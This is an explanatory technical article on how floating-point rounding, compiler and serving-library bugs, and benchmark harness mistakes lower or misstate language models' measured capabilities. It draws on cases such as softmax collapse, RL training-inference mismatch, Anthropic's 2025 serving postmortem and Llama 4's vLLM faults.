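The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. In FP16 it is 1 between 1,024 and 2,048, and 2 between 2,048 and 4,096. A program that counts by adding 1 therefore works until it reaches 2,048. The next result, 2,049, is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule rounds ties to the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 2,048. The total then stays there however many ones the program adds. A sum of 10,000 ones comes out as 2,048 in FP16, about 5 times too small. In BF16 the total stops at 256, about 39 times too small.

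The result is so bad because the errors are biased, which makes the total error grow in proportion to the number of additions. After the FP16 total reaches 2,048, each of the remaining 7,952 additions loses exactly 1, so the final error is 7,952. If each of those additions had instead been wrong by 1 up or down at random, most of the errors would have cancelled. The total error would then typically be about √7,952, or 89, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of additions.

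The usual remedy is to keep the running total in FP32 even when the numbers going into it have 16 bits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as standard practice for the many small updates that training makes to a network's weights. Adding the numbers in pairs and then adding the pairs' totals also helps, because each addition then combines numbers of similar size.

The private conversation behind the Llama 4 and Gemini 2 Pro rumours is also the source of a claim that this kind of error caused a slow start to GPT-4's training. According to this account, also unconfirmed, OpenAI's code used FP16 to add up numbers from many GPUs, and small contributions were lost when added to large totals. The account wrongly puts the threshold for this at 1,024. The mechanism is real, but repeatedly adding 1 is an extreme case, since gradients have mixed signs and partly cancel. Even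 if the story is true, we can't infer from it how much capability GPT-4 lost, because a run that continues after the bug is fixed can recover.

There is better evidence that biased rounding can ruin a training run. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) is about flash attention, a widely used routine that lets a language model relate the tokens of a long text to each other without storing a huge table of intermediate results. Users had reported since 2023 that training with it in low precision could fail. The researchers found that the routine's BF16 rounding errors tended to fall in the same direction, which steadily biased the weights. A small change to the routine removed this tendency, so the errors cancelled out and training became stable.

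### Softmax collapse

The stalled sum also occurs in the loss calculation. A network that chooses between answers first gives each one a raw score, z, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

qₖ = e^zₖ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Its gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is q − 1, so training pushes that logit up in proportion to 1 − q.

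Standard code first subtracts the largest logit from all the logits to avoid numbers too large to store. If the correct answer has the largest logit, its exponential becomes e⁰ = 1 and the sum of exponentials becomes 1 + r, where r is the total for the wrong answers. As the network assigns more probability to the correct answer, r shrinks. When r falls to half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent, the computer rounds 1 + r to 1. The computed probability is then exactly 1, so the loss and the correct logit's gradient are 0. In BF16 this happens once the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 99.6 per cent. In FP32 it happens when r is about 0.00000006.

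Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this fault softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. Researchers often study grokking on small puzzles, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. On small datasets, networks seemed to need weight decay to grok. Without it, they got every training example right but did no better than guessing on the rest.

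Prieto and colleagues trained small networks without weight decay and counted the examples on which the softmax had collapsed. Accuracy on new examples stopped rising when the collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit than with 32-bit floating-point numbers. When they deliberately set the correct answer's gradient to zero, progress stopped in much the same way.

They traced the collapse to growing logits. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower the loss further just by multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1. This doesn't change any answers, but it widens the correct logit's lead until r disappears.

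StableMax addresses the rounding error by replacing e^z in softmax with a function that changes more slowly: z + 1 when z is zero or more, and 1/(1 − z) when z is negative. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the exponentials are about 8,103, 0.0001 and 0.0001, whereas StableMax gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the small terms are no longer lost to rounding when the three are added. With this change, networks that had been stuck at guessing learned to generalise without weight decay. Their capability had been missing rather than hidden, since the weights had never learned the general rule.

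However, StableMax is a different function from softmax, so a gain from it could come from something other than better rounding. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it keeps the softmax formula and changes only how the code evaluates it. Standard code computes the correct logit's gradient as 1/(1 + r) − 1, while the new code computes −r/(1 + r). The two expressions are algebraically equal, but the second keeps r in the numerator, so r is not lost when 1 + r rounds to 1. For the logits 9, −9 and −9 in FP32, the standard code gives a gradient of zero, while the new code gives the right value, about −0.00000003.

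Such a tiny gradient matters because Adam, the most common optimizer, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a very small gradient can still produce a full-sized step. This division also explains why the loss in grokking experiments can sit near zero and then suddenly spike. While every example is past the rounding threshold, the gradients almost vanish and Adam's running average shrinks. When a few examples fall back below it, their gradients return to full size, Adam divides them by a very small number, and the weights jump. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) supports this explanation by showing that the spikes disappeared when only the loss calculation used FP64.

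Errors in arithmetic can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Barron and colleagues trained networks without weight decay to find the remainder when a² + b² is divided by 97. The standard and new code performed alike until both reached 61 per cent accuracy on new examples. Then a spike cut the standard code's accuracy to 23 per cent, while the new code went on to reach 85 per cent. On an easier puzzle with weight decay, the standard code averaged 94 per cent in FP32 and the new code averaged 100 per cent. The standard code also reached 100 per cent in FP64, which again suggests that rounding caused the shortfall.

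Barron and colleagues found a related fault in distillation, where a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities. They started a student with an exact copy of its teacher's weights, so the correct gradient was zero. The standard code computed the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways and subtracted them, which left a small gradient made entirely of rounding error. In BF16, Adam amplified this error until the student drifted from the teacher and lost some of the accuracy it had started with.

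These are small puzzles, and Barron and colleagues note that such extreme confidence and such close matches are uncommon in large-scale training. The repair code printed in the first version of their paper could return invalid numbers when all but one of the logits were effectively minus infinity. They attribute this error to an AI agent that had simplified the code for publication. The code used in their experiments did not have the error.

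### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Rounding has caused the most argument in reinforcement learning, which laboratories use to improve a language model's reasoning after pretraining. The model generates several answers to a problem, a checker rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. Developers usually generate the answers with one library, such as vLLM, and compute the gradients with another, such as Transformers.

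Both programs hold the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points. The order matters: in BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Let μ(y) be the probability of answer y in the program that writes it, and π(y) its probability in the program that computes gradients. If R(y) is the reward, the code should average

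R(y) · ∇ log π(y)

over answers drawn from π, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. But the answers come from μ, so the update is biased.

Suppose two answers are equally good and π gives each 50 per cent, but μ gives the first one 51 per cent. The first answer turns up slightly too often, so training makes it more probable. Many algorithms subtract the average reward, which removes the bias in this example but not in general.

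A standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). This ratio is a product over all the answer's tokens, so small differences can compound in long answers. If the programs differ by 0.1 per cent per token, always in the same direction, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 2.7. Such ratios make the updates erratic, so developers often cap them or discard extreme cases, which brings back some of the bias.

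Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attributed the mismatch to BF16, the usual number format for language models. FP16 has three more significand bits, so they expected it to make the training and inference programs agree more closely. Their main test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and 1,460 mathematics problems that it already solved in 20 to 80 per cent of its attempts. A sound training method should bring a model close to 100 per cent on such problems.

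With BF16, GRPO, a widely used algorithm, peaked at 73 per cent in one software framework and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. Only one corrected version of GRPO stayed stable in BF16. It reached 95 per cent, and scored 34 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With FP16 in both programs, the corresponding figures were 99 and 39 per cent, and the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller. FP16 also did better in tests on other models, including Qwen3-14B and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights.

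Qi and colleagues also ran the original DeepSeek weights in three formats without further training, which indicates whether the missing capability was hidden or lost. The weights scored 29.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in FP32, and no format was consistently best across the tests. Coarse rounding therefore hid little of what the finished weights could do, and the harm came from its effect on training.

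The results also bear on algorithmic progress. The competing algorithms performed very differently in BF16 but almost the same in FP16. Researchers had designed several of them to correct the mismatch, so much of their advantage over simpler algorithms came from compensating for rounding error.

### Is BF16 to blame?

In later experiments, FP16 narrowed the gap between the two programs, but the benefit varied. *Relax* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 0.0122 to 0.0016. The FP16 run began to earn positive rewards after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger effect on Qwen3-8B. The variety of the model's output grew during training instead of collapsing, although the researchers had combined FP16 with a second rounding fix.

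Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that FP16 did not prevent collapse on Qwen3 base models, but that cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch between training and inference small. They argue that the mismatch grows as training moves the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects, and that lowering the learning rate at the right moment prevents this. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also treats FP16 as a partial remedy, and proposes making the results of the training and inference programs identical to the last bit.

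*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends BF16 for reinforcement learning because FP16 has a narrow range. Gradients below about 0.00006 lose precision in FP16, and much smaller ones become zero. To avoid this, the code multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. The guide warns that this scaling often fails in reinforcement learning because the gradients are noisy. Qi and colleagues regard the scaling as mature and easy to use, but they acknowledge that very large models might exceed FP16's range.

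In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) removed the instability while still using BF16. They began with compilation, which can combine several operations into one and keep the intermediate results in FP32. Uncompiled code may round each of those results to BF16. On the same DeepSeek model, training was stable when both programs used compiled code or neither did, but it collapsed when only one did.

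The researchers then found three parts of the network where the two programs rounded at different points, and changed the training code to match the text-generation code. Four Qwen models that had collapsed with the default BF16 settings now trained stably. Matching only the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text was enough, though this change reduced the mismatch by only 3 to 22 per cent in the three models they measured before training.

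Neither BF16 alone nor the size of the mismatch therefore explains the collapses. Perhaps the remaining differences behave like random noise, while rounding at different points pushes the updates in a consistent direction. Ke and colleagues did not test this directly.

### Updates too small to reach the model

The two programs can also disagree because their weights differ slightly. Training software usually keeps an FP32 master copy and sends a version rounded to BF16 to the program that writes text. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If each update moves the master weight by 0.000001 in the same direction, about 60 updates pass before the rounded copy changes. Unlike the stalled sum, the master copy keeps these small changes, but the program that writes text runs without them until the rounded copy changes.

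Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured how far the BF16 copy of a model's weights lags behind the master weights. In Qwen3-1.7B, each training step changed only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of the weights in the BF16 copy, which lagged by 50 to 150 steps. On a test of 64 logic puzzles, one step raised the score of a model that used FP32 weights throughout from 17 to 84 per cent, while the BF16 copy stayed at 19 per cent over three steps. The common checks for a mismatch miss this lag because both probabilities they compare come from the rounded weights.

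Gao and Gao's remedy replaces ordinary rounding with a method that is correct on average. In its main version, a value a quarter of the way from one BF16 number to the next rounds up a quarter of the time. The remedy also computes gradients from the same copy of the model that generates the answers. In 25 matched pairs of runs, the run with the remedy scored more than one point higher in 18 pairs and lower in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. Both changes are necessary. When one version of the new rounding was used with the old gradient calculation, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs.

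In this case the hidden capability became a training problem, because the model kept producing answers with outdated weights and then learning from those answers. After training with ordinary rounding, the more precise master copy of the weights sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below its own BF16 copy. A laboratory that saved the master copy and tested only that would have underrated the model it had been running.

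### Faults in compilers and library routines

Even a compiler that works correctly can change a network's results by rounding at different points, and compilers can also contain bugs. PyTorch, a library for building and training networks, includes a compiler that turns a model's code into faster machine instructions. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 confirmed silent bugs in this compiler. Between April 2024 and April 2025, such bugs accounted for 19.2 per cent of the PyTorch reports that its developers marked as high priority, and compiler crashes for 19.6 per cent.

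Some of these bugs are arithmetic errors. The compiler may use a formula that is unstable for extreme values, or change the precision of a result. But in the largest group, with 25 cases, the code overwrites numbers in memory, often because the compiler fails to track which variables share the same memory. Another bug affected a model that was supposed to step through a stored list and return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because it kept using outdated instructions.

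A compiler bug prevented the language model OLMo from converging in training. Gradient descent could not compensate for this bug, although it had done so for the faulty matrix-multiplication routine described earlier. Errors in compiled code can also affect finished models. In a later case, compiled code on TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token.

Li and colleagues tried five existing testing tools on a benchmark of known PyTorch compiler bugs, and together the tools caught 33.8 per cent of them. The researchers then built a tool that uses a language model to modify existing tests, and it found 23 new bugs, 14 of which PyTorch's developers marked as high priority.

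A fault in torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds up a block of numbers, also caused problems in the training of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025. In the company's recording *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, its engineers explain that they used custom code for most calculations and PyTorch for some rare cases. A column by Timewell, a Japanese company, attributes the fault to incorrect memory access, which occurred only with certain data and paths through the code, rather than to rounding.

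The engineers describe a crash about once every hundred or thousand steps, which they could easily have dismissed. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* instead describes the result as "silent correctness failures". Incorrect memory access could cause both, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of the model's ability with and without the fault. The engineers do recall a big performance boost after they solved several problems early in the run, but they were talking about speed. The estimated time to finish training fell from about two years to something they could realistically wait for.

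## How do faults in the software that runs a finished model lower its score?

Engineers usually write the software that runs a finished model separately from its training code, and they design it for speed. Bugs in this software are the clearest case of hidden capability, because they lower the model's score without changing its weights. They are hard to notice because the model usually still writes fluent text.

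### The path of a request

A large service runs copies of a model on many servers, and a router picks the server for each request. The servers may differ in hardware and settings, so a routing mistake can send a request to one that handles it badly.

The server then places the conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, and a tokenizer converts the result into tokens. A model learns one layout in training and may answer less well if the markers are wrong or missing. Microsoft released its Phi-4 model with one mistake in the template and another in the tokenizer's definition, which named the wrong token as the end of an answer. Programs therefore did not stop at the real end marker and printed it as text. The programmer Willison (2025) writes in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that this explained the stray markers he had seen at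 the end of the model's answers.

Next, the forward pass runs the tokens through the network and produces a logit for every possible next token. Nearly all the arithmetic happens here, and serving libraries rearrange it heavily to save time. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in how vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3. Some of the model's layers should use only nearby text and others all of it, but vLLM applied the restriction to every layer. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped by nearly 30 per cent. In one arithmetic problem about a food order, the model correctly calculated the three costs as $15, $3 and $2, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a final bill of $100. When run in Transformers, the same model gave the right answer, $29. The developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

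The server then divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, turns them into probabilities with the softmax function and picks a token. A low temperature favours the most probable token, and at zero the program always picks it. At higher temperatures the program draws a token at random, usually after discarding unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total reaches p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first two. A bug that lost the first token would make the program pick one at most half as probable.

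The server adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the forward pass until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. It then converts the tokens back into text, and a parser separates the answer from any tool calls, which are commands to other programs. A length limit that is too low cuts off long answers, and a faulty parser can make a valid tool call unusable.

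Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, one wrong token can affect everything after it. If a fault spoils one token in 1,000, only about 14 per cent of 2,000-token answers will contain no spoiled tokens. A model can often recover from an odd word, but a wrong digit in the middle of a calculation may ruin the answer.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a detailed account of three serving bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Users suspected that the company was saving money at busy times, but Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

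The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to the way the company spread its traffic sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

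These averages understate what some users experienced. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting was less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Anthropic does not explain why servers with a longer context window gave worse answers to short requests.

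On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers introduced a second bug, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

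### How the most probable token disappeared

The remaining bug had a longer history and involved mixed numerical precision. Claude's code computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that processed them works natively in FP32, so the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time and left others in BF16. Each Claude model is spread over many chips, so ranking the tokens takes several operations that must agree with one another.

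Rounding can make two operations disagree about which token is most probable. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. The first is ahead in FP32, but both round to 0.4004 in BF16, and the program may break the tie in favour of the second. If one operation ranks the first token highest and another ranks the second highest, code that relies on their agreement can discard the wrong one. These numbers are illustrative, but Anthropic confirms that such a disagreement sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

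In December 2024, engineers noticed that the program occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and they added a workaround for that case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to mixed precision, and on 26 August they deployed rewritten code that corrected it. They also removed the workaround, since the cause seemed to be gone.

Repairing the first bug also exposed a second one, in the compiler, which the workaround had been masking, and the answers got worse. Claude's code ranked tokens with an approximate version of top-k, which saves time by allowing mistakes among the least probable tokens it returns, where they should hardly matter. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

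This second fault was hard to diagnose because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, though engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which no longer slowed the system as much as it once had.

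### Why the company's tests missed the damage

Anthropic's engineers test changes on benchmarks and try them on a small group of servers first, but neither step revealed the bugs. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a bad token need not lead to a wrong final answer, and partly because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A rare fault barely moves a score. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a test correctly and a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests. Even if the fault ruined every affected answer, the score would drop only to 79.4. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. If the fault affected 16 per cent of requests, the score would drop to about 67. That would be easy to notice, but only if the test requests passed through the faulty router during the hour when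 the fault was that common. After the incident, the company decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use, which suggests that its earlier tests had not covered the router properly.

Complaints from users, who judged individual answers rather than averages, prompted the investigation. But each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so together the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's account establishes that the bugs hid capability, but it doesn't show how much because Anthropic published no scores from before and after the repairs.

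### The same model in a different product

A program built around a model can also hide its capability, even when the software that serves the model works correctly. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Programmers who called the models directly through the company's API were unaffected.

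Only one of the changes contained a coding mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to its reasons for each step. From 26 March, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

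The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce, and staff needed more than a week to find the cause. The engineers later had two Claude models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

In the other two cases, the code did what the company intended. On 4 March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program appear frozen. On 16 April it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final answer. The company had found no harm from this instruction in weeks of testing, but on one evaluation in a broader set, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 fell by 3 per cent. The company reversed both changes, and the scores and answers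 improved again, but by the definition used here only fixing the reasoning bug was a repair.

As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, and the company's evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. A benchmark run through the API could have detected the 2025 bugs but would have shown nothing wrong in 2026, because it tests the model with different software around it than Claude Code users have.

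### Seventy silent errors in open serving software

Gu and colleagues, from the University of Washington and Amazon, collected 90 silent errors from public bug reports for vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving libraries, and studied the 70 whose reports the developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8 per cent, was normal-looking text that scored lower on benchmarks. In other cases the model produced nonsense, gave different results for identical input or wrote tool calls that other programs could not read.

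The causes were spread fairly evenly across the software. The examples below come from the same paper, but not all of them are among the 70.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of the serving library | 30.6% | A faulty recording of GPU commands, which the library replays to save time, spoiled the output of a speech-recognition model |
| Definition or settings of the model | 25.5% | The program left out the token that marks the beginning of a text, and Gemma 3 did worse on school mathematics problems |
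| Routines for particular chips | 24.5% | Numbers in a 4-bit version of Qwen3 grew too large for their format |
| Rounding alone | 19.4% | A running total in BF16 accumulated errors |

The last example is a less extreme form of the stalled sum. Like the surveys of training bugs, the sample contains only errors that someone noticed and reported.

In about half of the cases, developers looked for the cause by comparing the library with another one that gave correct results. Ekka, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, automates this comparison. A language model first matches the corresponding parts of the two programs and writes code that puts their intermediate results into the same layout. For each part, Ekka then calculates

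R = ‖X − Y‖ / ‖X′ − Y‖

X is the suspect program's output, X′ is the reference program's output at the same low precision, and Y is the reference program's output at full precision. The bars stand for the overall size of a difference. R is close to 1 if the suspect program is only as imprecise as the low-precision reference. Ekka searches for the earliest part after which R stays above 1.5. In tests, R was below about 1.4 for 99 per cent of the correct parts and ranged from 3 to more than 1,000 for the faulty parts.

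On 17 known bugs, Ekka listed the faulty part among its top three candidates in 80 per cent of single attempts, and in 88 per cent of cases when it had five attempts. Its single-attempt result was 28 to 34 per cent better than those of two general-purpose coding agents that used the same language model. A diagnosis cost about $30 on average. Ekka also located four new errors, which the libraries' developers confirmed.

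These results apply to faults in the model's definition and in chip routines, which together caused half of the errors. Ekka requires a correct reference program and a difference that appears every time, so it is poorly suited to routing mistakes or bugs that disappear when an engineer turns on debugging tools.

### One set of weights, many providers

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one, so comparing its scores across providers directly tests their serving software. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI ran several open models through a range of providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs for each. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored around 80 per cent at the best providers, Together and Fireworks, and below 40 per cent at Mancer and AtlasCloud. The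 Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures from Epoch's chart of 15 providers.

The low scores partly reflect failed requests, which Epoch AI retried up to three times and then counted as wrong answers, so they don't show how often the model's calculations were wrong. Some providers refused requests because too many arrived at once. Others, including Mancer and AtlasCloud, returned empty or incomplete answers, and a few imposed a lower length limit than they advertised. If a provider ran the network perfectly but lost half of the answers this way, a score of 80 would fall to 40. Epoch AI does not normally publish scores with so many failed requests, so its regular results should contain much less of this error.

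The route to a provider also affected results. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI sent it requests directly, but requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many providers, led to refusals and cut-off answers. OpenRouter also failed to pass on the correct reasoning-effort setting when Amazon ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance. A researcher using this route to study whether longer reasoning helps would have concluded that it does not.

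Z.ai reports that GLM-4.6 scores 81 per cent on GPQA Diamond. *Chutes GLM-4.6 GPQA Diamond* (jondurbin, 2025) describes a rerun at the provider Chutes, using Z.ai's own test code, that also gave 81.0 per cent. The rerun was meant to defend Chutes's reputation, but it came with full settings and raw results, so it is good evidence that the weights can reach this score outside Z.ai's servers.

### Why new models suffer most

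Epoch AI found that providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. This compares only a few models, but there are good reasons to expect newer models to be served worse. When a laboratory changes the design of its network, each serving library's developers must write new code for it. At launch, few people have used that code and reported its faults, and few independent scores exist to check it against. Evaluators still want to test the model immediately, so the scores that attract the most attention come from the least mature software.

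Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is one example. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) describes a model, accessed through OpenRouter, that repeated the same two words until it ran out of tokens. On 7 April, Ahmed Al-Dahle of Meta acknowledged reports of mixed quality across services. He said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and expected it would be "several days" before outside software ran them properly (quoted in ITPro, *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*).

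One of the faults was in vLLM's normalisation code. Llama 4 relates tokens to one another through parallel calculations called heads, and each head's numbers should be rescaled separately. vLLM rescaled them together until version 0.8.4, whose release notes list the correction. Suppose one head holds 3 and 3, and another 0.3 and 0.3. Dividing each pair by its own root mean square turns all four numbers into 1. Dividing all four by their shared root mean square gives about 1.41, 1.41, 0.14 and 0.14, so the second head's numbers are about a seventh of the correct size. Unsloth reports that the correction raised accuracy on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 68.58 to 71.53 per cent.

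Two other programs set a small constant in the same step ten times too low, and Unsloth's developers also helped to correct that. One was Transformers, the library that engineers commonly use as the reference when they check serving software. A comparison like Ekka's can mislead when the reference is faulty, as it may well be in the first days after a release.

The accounting-software company Digits tested Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two models Meta had released, before and after updating vLLM. Digits' *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* reports that accuracy on the company's own test rose from 46.4 to 51.9 per cent and average response time fell from 4.89 to 1.98 seconds. The rate of invented information rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.58 per cent. The update contained many changes, so the normalisation fix may account for only part of the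 gain.

Scout's published scores also rose because of a change in grading. The testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A", and Scout's score on its index went from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Crediting the whole rise in Scout's scores that month to better serving software would therefore overestimate the effect of the bugs.

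The serving faults could partly explain Llama 4's poor reception. Unlike the rumour about expert choice, this explanation does not require a mistake in training, though it does not rule one out. The faults were large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. In Digits' first test, Scout ranked below Llama 3.3-70B, an older Meta model that serving libraries had supported for months. After the update, Scout ranked above it.

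## How do mistakes in a test misstate what a model can do?

A model with sound weights and correct serving code can still get a wrong score if the test contains a mistake. Llama 4 Scout gained seven points on one index when the testers relaxed a grading rule, although the model had not changed. Most serving bugs lower scores, but evaluation bugs can also raise them, because a grader may be loose enough to accept wrong answers as well as strict enough to reject right ones.

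### Where a test can go wrong

Suppose a test includes this question: "A recipe for four people needs 250 grams of flour. How much flour is needed for ten people?" The right answer is 625 grams. A mistake in any of six places can make the test result wrong.

| Place | Score too low | Score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | The question leaves out how many people the recipe serves | The question accidentally includes the answer |
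| Environment | The task requires a calculator program that nobody installed | A file of answers is still on the test machine |
| Prompt and settings | A length limit cuts off the model before it reaches an answer | The worked examples in the prompt include this question |
| Answer extraction | The harness picks out the first number, 250 | The harness looks for 625 anywhere and finds it among several guesses |
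| Grading | The grader rejects "0.625 kg" | The grader accepts an empty answer |
| Labelling of results | The harness records a low-effort run as a high-effort one | The harness records a high-effort run as a low-effort one |

TauBench, in which a model deals with a simulated user, counted empty responses as successes, according to Kapoor (2025) in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

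*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common such mistakes are. An AI agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7 per cent of them and only minor faults in another 15.1 per cent. Mathematics had the lowest share of tasks with major faults, at 13.2 per cent, and most of those faults were in the wording of the questions. Tests of safety and alignment had the highest share, at 42.2 per cent, mostly because of faults in the grading, which often relies on a second language model or a long list of criteria.

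These figures include false alarms and leave out faults that the agent missed. In one check, Wang and colleagues compared the findings of an earlier version of the agent with corrections that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had made independently. The agent found 14 of the maintainers' 21 faults. Ten of its 24 findings did not closely match any fault on the maintainers' list, though that list was incomplete.

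### Three scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower on the MMLU test there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with four options each. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running the test. The leaderboard used one from the research group EleutherAI, Meta had adapted the code of the test's creators, and Stanford had written its own for a collection of tests called HELM.

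| Model | EleutherAI | HELM | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.488 | 0.637 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.457 | 0.583 | 0.584 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.527 | 0.571 | 0.558 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.333 | 0.256 | 0.262 |

The programs used the same questions but determined the model's answer in different ways. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model gave some other word a higher probability. HELM had the model write its answer, so a model that wrote another word got no credit. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

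When a test compares the probabilities of complete answers, their length affects the result. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.125 and a five-token answer has a probability of about 0.03. Unless the code corrects for length, the shorter answer scores higher even though its individual tokens are no more likely.

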